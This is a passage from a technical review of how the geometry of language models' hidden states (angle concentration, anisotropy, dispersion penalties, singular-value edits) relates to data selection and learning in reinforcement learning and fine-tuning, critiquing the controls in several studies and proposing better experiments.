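Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

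The selection method has three steps:

1. **Sort.** Before training, the model processes every question once, without writing an answer. GAIN-RL sorts the questions by *C*_intra + *C*_inter, highest first. For about 7,000 GSM8K questions and the smallest model, this takes less than ten minutes on one A100 GPU.
2. **Sample.** In each round, it draws *n* = 1,024 questions. The probability of drawing the question at position *i* follows a bell curve around a centre *μ*, which starts at the top of the list.
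3. **Move the centre.** After each round, the centre moves according to the average accuracy and concentration of the sampled questions:

*μ*_new = *μ* + (*n*/2) tanh(2(accuracy − 0.5)) + (*n*/2) tanh(0.5 *C*)

*C* is the average of *C*_intra + *C*_inter, and tanh keeps each term between −512 and 512 places. The first term moves the centre 275 places down the list, towards less concentrated questions, when accuracy is 80%, and 275 places up when it is 20%.

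The angle term varies much less. If *C* lies between 0.8 and 1.2, for example, this term moves the centre down by 195 to 275 places. It therefore acts mostly as a constant downward shift, and most of the variation in the centre's movement comes from accuracy. The shift also lowers the accuracy at which the centre stops moving. When *C* is 1, the two terms cancel at 25% accuracy rather than at the nominal target of 50%.

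At 50% accuracy and with *C* = 1, the centre moves 237 places per round and would reach the end of a list of 7,500 questions in about 32 rounds. On a small dataset, the preference for concentrated questions may therefore last only a fraction of the run.

### Results

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained three models on a mixed set of mathematics problems and one on programming problems. They compared GAIN-RL with ordinary GRPO and, in mathematics, with AdaRFT, which chooses questions by existing difficulty ratings. The table gives the average score after 200 epochs and the number of epochs needed to match ordinary GRPO's final score. The mathematics averages are recalculated from the six benchmark scores because two of the printed averages are off by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

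| Model | GRPO | AdaRFT | GAIN-RL | Epochs to match GRPO, AdaRFT | Epochs to match GRPO, GAIN-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.5 | 41.1 | 42.6 | 150 | 80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.8 | 27.2 | 28.5 | 140 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.9 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 150 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (programming) | 26.7 | – | 28.8 | – | 110 |

GAIN-RL thus reached GRPO's final score 2.5 to 2.9 times as fast in mathematics and 1.8 times as fast in programming. An "epoch" here is probably not a full pass through the data, because the appendix describes the same runs as about 200 steps and the algorithm draws 1,024 questions per step.

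These ratios make modest differences in accuracy look large. If GRPO gains only one point between epochs 80 and 200, a method that is one point ahead at epoch 80 counts as 2.5 times as fast. Wang and colleagues also tested the models every five epochs, and a noisy curve will often reach a target accuracy before its average does.

Some of the benchmarks are very small. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10.00% to 13.33%, which is one more problem out of 30. Its gain of 4.8 points on AMC 2023 is four problems out of 83. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the gain there, from 84.2% to 88.1%, is unlikely to be due to the choice of test questions. It could still be due to chance in the training run, since the paper doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds, but this is less likely because GAIN-RL did better in all four models.

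GAIN-RL also improved results in smaller experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. When trained only on GSM8K, the model reached 53.2% with GAIN-RL, compared with 48.4% with GRPO. With PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the gain was 2.8 points.

Wang and colleagues also used GAIN-RL to train this model on halves of the MATH dataset chosen in different ways. A half that favoured concentrated questions gave better results than the full dataset. A random half was slightly worse than the full dataset and about as good as ordinary GRPO with all the data. A half that favoured unconcentrated questions gave poor and unstable results. So the ranking contains information about which questions help this model.

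The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, are less informative about the angles. GAIN-RL still improved on GRPO when the centre moved according to accuracy alone or concentration alone, though by less than with both. A version without sorting improved at first and later got worse. But this version also permanently discarded questions once the model answered them all correctly, and Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the forgetting this caused, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order. Shuffling the list while keeping the sampler unchanged would isolate it.

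### Short questions and easy questions

Angle concentration depends partly on length, because *C*_intra includes each token's cosine with itself, which favours short questions. If the average cosine between different tokens is *c*, a question with *L* tokens has the score

*C*_intra = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*L*

With *c* = 0.5, a question of 50 tokens scores 0.510 and one of 200 tokens scores 0.5025, although their tokens are equally concentrated. This difference of 0.0075 would hardly affect the order if scores typically differ by 0.1 between questions, but would change it a great deal if they differ by 0.01. Leaving out the self-cosines would remove this problem with no drawback.

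It wouldn't remove every effect of length. Neighbouring tokens may have more similar states than distant ones, and a short question has fewer pairs of distant tokens. Longer mathematics questions also tend to involve more steps.

An experiment in the appendix is weak evidence that the self-cosines aren't responsible for the gains. *C*_inter compares tokens from different segments, so it contains no self-cosines. Wang and colleagues multiplied it by various weights before adding it to *C*_intra, then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH. Accuracy was 36.2% with a weight of 0.25, 37.4% with the standard weight of 1, and 38.4% with a weight of 4. A larger weight gives the self-cosines less influence, so it should have reduced the gains if they came from the self-cosines. However, the whole range is only 2.2 percentage points, and each weight seems to have been tested only once.

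Difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. If concentrated questions are easier for the untrained model, it would master them first whether or not their angles affect learning. Difficulty could also explain the half-data result. If the model solves a question in 2% of attempts, all eight answers will be wrong 85% of the time, and with identical rewards the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. At a 50% success rate, the chance of eight identical rewards is below 1%. A half full of very hard questions would therefore teach a small model little, whatever their angles.

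The paper comes closest to controlling for difficulty in its comparison with AdaRFT. GAIN-RL did better, but AdaRFT's difficulty ratings don't come from the model being trained. This matters because difficulty can differ between models. When Wang and colleagues had two small models answer the first 100 GSM8K questions ten times each, the models often succeeded on different questions. Ordering the questions by the model's own success rate would be a stricter comparison, but they didn't test this. The appendices also contain no comparison between questions of equal length or equal difficulty.

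Easy questions are not always the best to train on either. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) divided factual questions by how often a model answered them correctly in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning. Training only on questions the model never got right recovered, on average, 83% of the gain from the full dataset. Training on those it got right more than half the time recovered 31%. *CircuitLens* (2026), which selects mathematics problems by a score based on a model's internal circuits, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model benefited from unfamiliar problems, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned more from familiar ones. The model in the half-data experiment had only half a billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger models.

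### Selecting examples by their gradients

If concentration matters because it enlarges the gradient, one could measure the gradient directly. *LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this and found that large gradients are a poor guide for choosing examples. GRPO averages the gradient over an answer's tokens, whose contributions partly cancel, so longer answers tend to have smaller gradients. Selecting examples by the inner product of their gradients therefore favoured questions with short answers and led to worse models.

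LearnAlign uses the angle between gradients instead. After a short warm-up, it estimates the model's success rate *p* on each question and compares every pair of questions *i* and *j*:

score = *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) · *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) · cos(*g*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ)

Here *g* is the gradient from one question. The method picks the questions with the highest average score. These are neither too easy nor too hard, and their gradients align with those of the rest of the dataset.

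Training on 1,000 GSM8K questions chosen by LearnAlign brought Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 77.5%, compared with 75.6% for a random selection and 77.0% for the full dataset. Without the success rates, the score was 75.6%, the same as random selection. The success rates mattered less in a test with Qwen2.5-3B and a harder, more varied dataset. In that test, GSM8K accuracy was 70.5% with a random selection, 77.5% with gradient angles alone and 79.3% with the full method.

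Another ablation, more directly relevant to hidden states, replaced the cosine between gradients with a measure of similarity between the model's features and kept the rest of the method. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 79.3% to 79.1% in the larger model, but from 77.5% to 75.7% in the smaller one. Similarity between hidden representations may work almost as well as similarity between gradients in some cases. But the score still included the success rates, which could also account for much of the 79.1%.

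*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a target, the average gradient on a small set of trusted problems. It chooses the training problems whose gradients have the highest cosine with this target, and repeats the selection throughout training because the gradients change as the model does. The table compares the method with three others in difficult conditions.

| Training problems | Random | Success rate near 50% | LearnAlign | GradAlign |
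|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half have random rewards | 37.2 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| 12% come from the target task | 10.4 | 15.2 | 28.2 | 34.0 |
| Uncurated problems from the web | 45.0 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 47.1 |

GradAlign did best each time, but it used a set of trusted problems as a guide and needed an estimated 65% more compute than unfiltered training. Selecting by the inner product, which also favors large gradients, worked worse than selecting by the cosine.

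The experiment with random rewards exposes a limit of angle concentration. For half of the problems, a coin flip decided whether an answer earned a reward. These corrupted problems appeared to have a success rate near 50%, so choosing problems by that rate failed, and over 80% of the selection was corrupted. Only 18% of the problems in GradAlign's first selection were corrupted.

GAIN-RL's initial ranking could not have distinguished examples with correct rewards from examples with coin-flip rewards. It depends only on the angle concentration of the prompt's hidden states, which is the same whatever the reward. This is a practical consequence of the theory leaving out error signals.

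### A related signal from the model's reasoning

Distances between hidden states can also help to choose data. In *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) let the model answer each question once. They average the hidden state over all layers at the start and end of its reasoning, and take the distance between the two averages. Their method, SHIFT, favours questions with a large distance but also spreads the selection over different kinds of questions.

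Training on 7 of 350 MATH questions chosen by SHIFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 40.0% to 62.7%. Random selections gave 53.7%, averaged over five seeds, and choosing the questions with the least predictable wording gave 60.0%. SHIFT's lead over the wording rule amounts to four questions on the 150-question test. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, that lead was less than one percentage point.

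Wu and colleagues include two checks that GAIN-RL lacks. On medical questions, the distance was almost unrelated to the length of the answer (a rank correlation of 0.06) and weakly related to the length of the question (−0.28). They also trained the model separately on each of ten mathematics questions, the five with the largest distances and the five with the smallest. Training on a question with a large distance raised accuracy by 12.6 to 17.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 to 12.0 for a question with a small distance. This directly tests whether the distance predicts learning from single examples. But they did not match the questions for difficulty, and the distance depends on the lengths of the hidden states as well as the angle between them.

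### How to separate angle from length and difficulty

Nobody seems to have independently replicated GAIN-RL, and the experiments with LearnAlign, GradAlign and SHIFT don't include it as a baseline. A controlled test would not be especially complicated.

Researchers could first sample 64 answers to each question from the untrained model to estimate its success rate to within about 6 percentage points (one standard error). They would then group questions of similar length, topic and success rate, and split each group at its median concentration, calculated without the self-cosines. The two resulting training sets would differ in their angles but hardly at all in length or difficulty. The researchers would train a model on each set using ordinary GRPO with uniform sampling, so that no accuracy feedback could affect the result.

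If the model still learned faster from the concentrated set, the angles would contain information that length and success rate don't. Measuring the gradients of both sets would show whether the advantage comes with larger gradients, as Wang and colleagues propose. If the two sets performed equally well, concentration would probably be a proxy for difficulty. It could still be useful, because computing it takes a single pass through the prompt instead of 64 written answers.

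A second experiment could keep GAIN-RL's sampler unchanged and vary only the order of the list. The list could be sorted by concentration in either direction, by the model's own success rate, or by question length, or it could be shuffled. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) uses a similar design for fine-tuning on mathematics, varying only the order and keeping the data, training objective and budget the same in every run.

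Both experiments need several seeds. Suppose final accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point across seeds. With three runs per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.8 points, so a true gain of one point would be hard to detect. Twelve runs per method reduce the standard error to 0.4 points. *DataFlex-RL* (2026), a platform for testing whether data selection improves on uniform sampling, uses twelve matched seeds for its main comparison and keeps the rest of the GRPO recipe fixed.

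## Interventions on geometry: changing the angles and observing the result

GAIN-RL changes which questions a model learns from, so the questions' length and difficulty can change along with the angles. A more direct experiment changes the angles while keeping the data and training settings fixed. Settings such as batch size then can't produce a misleading correlation, so a reliable change in performance must come from the intervention.

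It doesn't have to come from the angles, though. Researchers usually intervene by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · penalty

A penalty on the angles between hidden states acts only through weights that all tokens share, so it also moves states it doesn't target. At the last layer, it changes the model's predictions directly. It can also act like a lower learning rate. If the penalty adds an unrelated gradient of equal size, the number by which Adam divides each update grows by a factor of √2, and the ordinary loss moves the weight only 71% as far. A convincing test therefore needs control penalties that disturb the model equally but don't change the angles being studied.

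### Pulling correct answers together

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, tested whether reinforcement learning works better if the hidden states of correct answers point the same way. Their method, Hidden-Align, adds a penalty to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The model writes ten answers to each mathematics problem. For every correct one, Hidden-Align takes the final-layer state of the token just before the marker that opens the final answer. The penalty is

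1 − average of cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) over all pairs of correct answers to the same problem

with λ = 0.001. The gradient on each state is perpendicular to that state, so the penalty pushes it to turn, not to grow. Even without the penalty, these states have an average cosine of about 0.84, compared with about 0.4 in the middle of the reasoning.

The table gives the average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

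| Model | Before reinforcement learning | DAPO | DAPO with Hidden-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.8 | 37.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.5 | 52.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.8 | 60.3 | 65.7 |

Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

Their controls make it less clear that the angles are responsible. They trained Qwen3-4B with other penalties on the same states and tested it on four of the benchmarks:

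| Penalty | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (DAPO) | 41.7 |
| Pull correct answers together (Hidden-Align) | 49.7 |
| Push all answers apart | 45.3 |
| Push incorrect answers apart | 44.4 |
| Pull all answers together | 42.6 |
| Push correct answers away from incorrect ones | 41.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that only Hidden-Align gives consistent improvement, but pushing all answers apart beat DAPO on all four benchmarks. If smaller angles between correct answers fully explained Hidden-Align's gain, pushing all answers apart should have done harm. They also tried other token positions, layers and values of λ. Ten of the 15 single-penalty variants other than Hidden-Align ended 1 to 4 points above DAPO. The DAPO run may have scored low by chance, or almost any small penalty may help. Either could account for up to half of Hidden-Align's 7.9-point gain in this comparison.

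The result is also surprisingly sensitive to λ, the strength of the penalty. Halving λ removed three quarters of the gain, and multiplying it by five put the model below DAPO. This sensitivity weakens another control, in which aligning next-token scores instead of hidden states gained less than one point. A penalty on scores may need a different λ, and the control used only one value.

Teaching the model to mark its answers reliably is probably not the main way the penalty helps. It could have this effect because the final-layer state at this position predicts the marker itself. But if that were the main explanation, pulling all answers together should have worked too, and it gained only 0.9 points.

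Wang and colleagues also tracked the alignment of correct answers in the DAPO run without the penalty. Alignment grew early in training, though less than with Hidden-Align, and broke down sharply around steps 400 to 500. The accuracy of both models peaked around steps 160 to 200 and then declined. The breakdown came too late to have started this decline, which also happened in the model whose states stayed aligned. The breakdown also can't explain the reported gains if the best checkpoints came from around the peak, as seems likely.

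### Why anisotropy penalties gave conflicting results

Hidden-Align makes a few selected states more similar. Most earlier penalties made all states or embeddings less similar, because researchers saw anisotropy as a defect. In 2019, Gao and colleagues proposed penalising the average cosine and reported modest gains. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributed repetitive, unnatural text to anisotropy and reported better text from a model trained to have more isotropic states. But the method also changed how the model chose each next token, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* argued that penalising every embedding also disturbs those the model has already learned well, and limited the gradients of rare tokens instead.

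In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks with five random seeds each. One version used the cosine penalty on the last layer, and another used their own penalty, I-STAR, which can raise or lower isotropy across all layers. The cosine penalty scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of the 27 combinations of model and task. Using I-STAR to make the states less isotropic scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in 21, with an average gain of 0.35 points over all 27.

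The average gain is small, and I-STAR had a slight advantage because it had extra settings to tune. The trend across penalty settings is better evidence. When Rudman and Eickhoff varied the penalty in both directions, scores tended to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly on three of the tasks.

The two penalties change different things. I-STAR uses a measure called IsoScore*, which Rudman and Eickhoff define in several steps that simplify to

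IsoScore* = (*N* − 1)/(*d* − 1), with *N* = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and *N* is roughly the number of directions that hold the variance. The score is 1 when all *d* directions hold equal variance, so that *N* = *d*, and 0 when one direction holds all the variance.

The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, and all their variance lies along the second axis, so IsoScore* is 0. Subtracting 10 from each first coordinate gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1, but the covariance matrix, and therefore IsoScore*, does not change. The cosine penalty had much the same effect in the real models. It moved the mean towards zero but left IsoScore* between 0.004 and 0.007 on a sentiment task, which corresponds to about four to six directions out of 768.

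A less even spread may also have helped because most of the tasks were classification with a few labels. In a fully collapsed classifier with two classes, all the variance lies along the line between the class means, so IsoScore* is exactly 0. A penalty that spreads the variance over more directions works against this collapse. A language model has to separate tens of thousands of tokens and keep different contexts apart, so the result may not hold there. Rudman and Eickhoff leave open whether it holds for pretraining.

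Spreading states only within each class is one way to avoid the conflict with collapse. Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky (2025) did this in *Shrink the longest* while fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa on two classification tasks. In BERT, the strongest direction's share of the variance fell from 73% to 48% on a paraphrase task and from 66% to 47% on a grammar task. Performance changed little, from 0.892 to 0.889 on the first task and from 0.575 to 0.588 on the second. Kudrjashov and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison by Ding and colleagues, in which none of the several methods tested for increasing isotropy consistently improved fine-tuned models. Quite large changes in the spread therefore seem to have little effect on classification performance.

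### Spreading the states of language models

In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on next-token prediction, using Wikipedia text, and both raised and lowered the average cosine between final-layer states. The table gives the perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) after 1,000 steps.

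| Learning rate | No penalty | States pushed apart | States pulled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.3 | 108.2 | 137.0 |
| 0.0007 | 96.7 | 93.6 | 124.2 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 101.7 |

Changing the geometry in both directions is a good design, but the result of forcing all the final states together is less informative than the other. The unembedding matrix can give different predictions only if the states differ, so forcing them together conflicts with the task itself. The harm this causes is weak evidence about the effects of the smaller differences that arise naturally between models.

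The benefit of pushing states apart is small, and Li and colleagues picked the best of 11 penalty strengths for each learning rate. Halving the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 lowered perplexity by 28 points, far more than the penalty did. If the penalty works partly by slowing the ordinary updates, it should help less at lower learning rates, and its benefit did shrink from about three points to one at the lowest rate. The runs also used only about 33 million tokens, so the penalty may speed up early learning without improving the final model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't definitively establish causality.

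Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*. They continued training four pretrained models on 200 million tokens, with a penalty that pushes each text's token states apart in every layer. For comparison, they also tried adding noise to the input embeddings and periodically resetting them. They averaged the scores over ten benchmarks and, for the trained versions, three random seeds.

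| Model | Before | Ordinary training | Noise | Resets | Push-apart penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 37.8 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 38.1 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.1 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 46.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.2 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 53.9 | 55.7 |

The penalty did best in all four models, though its lead over resets in GPT-2 was not statistically significant. The comparison makes it less likely that just any disturbance would have helped as much, but doesn't rule this out, because Liu and colleagues did not match the treatments by how much they disturbed the model. In GPT-2, the score stayed between 35.3 and 35.6 as λ varied from 0.01 to 1. The result therefore doesn't depend on careful tuning, unlike Hidden-Align's, but a stronger penalty didn't bring a larger gain either.

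They also pretrained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens with and without the penalty. The average score was 34.8 without the penalty and 36.0 with it, with gains on six benchmarks and losses on four. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accounted for well over half of the total gain. Most scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per benchmark. If so, a difference of 1.2 points in the average could easily be due to chance.

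These results don't directly contradict Rudman and Eickhoff, since a penalty on raw cosines mainly shrinks the shared component. But Liu and colleagues also tested a penalty on correlations between coordinates, which should make the spread around the mean more even. This second penalty improved on ordinary training by 0.3 to 0.7 points in the four models, so the type of task probably matters as well as the measure. Researchers could check this by applying both penalties to one pretrained model, on next-token prediction and on classification, and reporting the average cosine and IsoScore* each time.

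The coordinates that cause anisotropy can also be essential to a model. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, selected the roughly 5% of coordinates whose mean values were unusually far from zero. Removing them raised perplexity from 10 to over a million, while removing the same number of random coordinates raised it only to 35. The comparison is uneven, however, because the selected coordinates have much larger values, so removing them changes the states far more.

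Their training experiment is more relevant to learning. They froze all the original weights and used GRPO to train only one scaling factor per coordinate after each layer, which changes the angles directly. On 500 competition mathematics problems, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 70.0% to 79.5%, compared with 77.2% for GRPO on all the weights. Scaling all but the 5% of coordinates that are anisotropic worked nearly as well, so the model could learn the task without rescaling those coordinates. They may still have changed, because later layers compute them from the rescaled states.

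### Editing singular values against edits of equal size

The best-controlled intervention on geometry is made during a single forward pass, with no training. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) test whether the spread of the hidden states affects how strongly later layers attend to the first token. They take the matrix of all token states in a prompt after one layer, subtract the mean state, and compute the singular value decomposition of the rest. They then change up to 32 of the largest singular values and reassemble the matrix. The mean, the singular vectors and the total variance stay the same, but the angles between tokens change. For example, if four states lie at (±2, ±1), the cosine between (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 0.6. Halving the singular value of the first axis moves these two states to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine becomes 0. Rescaling all four states to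 restore the total variance doesn't affect that cosine.

Yang and Song learned the pattern of changes from training prompts by comparing states close to forming a sink with states further from it. They made the edit after the layer had computed its attention, and checked that this attention stayed the same. They also applied random changes to the singular values, with the same ‖*H*′ − *H*‖/‖*H*‖ as the learned edit. The table compares sink strength in later layers after a learned edit and after its opposite.

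| Model | Difference in later sink strength | *p*, against random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | −0.008 | 0.03 |
| GLM-Z1 | −0.015 | 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS | +0.056 | 0.05 |

The effects are small and the p-values are not very low. The GPT-OSS result is more convincing than its p-value suggests, because Yang and Song fixed the layer, the edit and the outcome before testing 30 new prompts, and the difference was positive for all 30. Random edits of the same size can't explain these results. But the sign of the effect differs between models, so even if the effect is causal, it doesn't establish a general rule that a certain spectrum produces stronger sinks.

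Yang and Song also followed the edits through later layers. In Qwen2.5, only about 24% of the intended change in the spectrum remained, and the overall change in the states had a cosine of 0.18 with the original edit. In GPT-OSS, 96–100% of the intended change remained, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.81. An intervention at one layer can therefore become a rather different intervention a few layers later. They also acknowledge that the edited states may be unlike any that the model produces naturally.

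### Which claims about learning have had such a test

No one has yet tested any general claim about angles and learning with controls this strict. Nadaf came closest, by removing particular directions throughout fine-tuning and using random directions as a control.

| Claim | What researchers have changed | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with more similar token states teach a model faster | The choice of prompts | Different angles for the same prompts |
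| Similar states in both answers make DPO lower the preferred answer's probability | The choice of answer pairs | Different angles for the same pairs |
| Aligning correct answers improves reinforcement learning | The states, through a penalty | Repeated runs and equally strong control penalties |
| A large shared component holds language models back | The states, through penalties | Controls that disturb the model equally |
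| Compression during pretraining brings new abilities | Token frequencies and the loss, in a toy model | A test in a language model |
| Certain directions let bad behaviour spread during fine-tuning | The directions themselves | Random directions with equal variance |

Researchers could adapt the singular-value experiment to training. They would edit the hidden states in every forward pass of a fine-tuning run, leaving the data and the loss unchanged, and make random edits of the same size in parallel runs. After training, they would test all the models with the edits switched off. If the targeted edit consistently changed how fast the model learned and the random edits didn't, the geometry would partly explain the learning speed.
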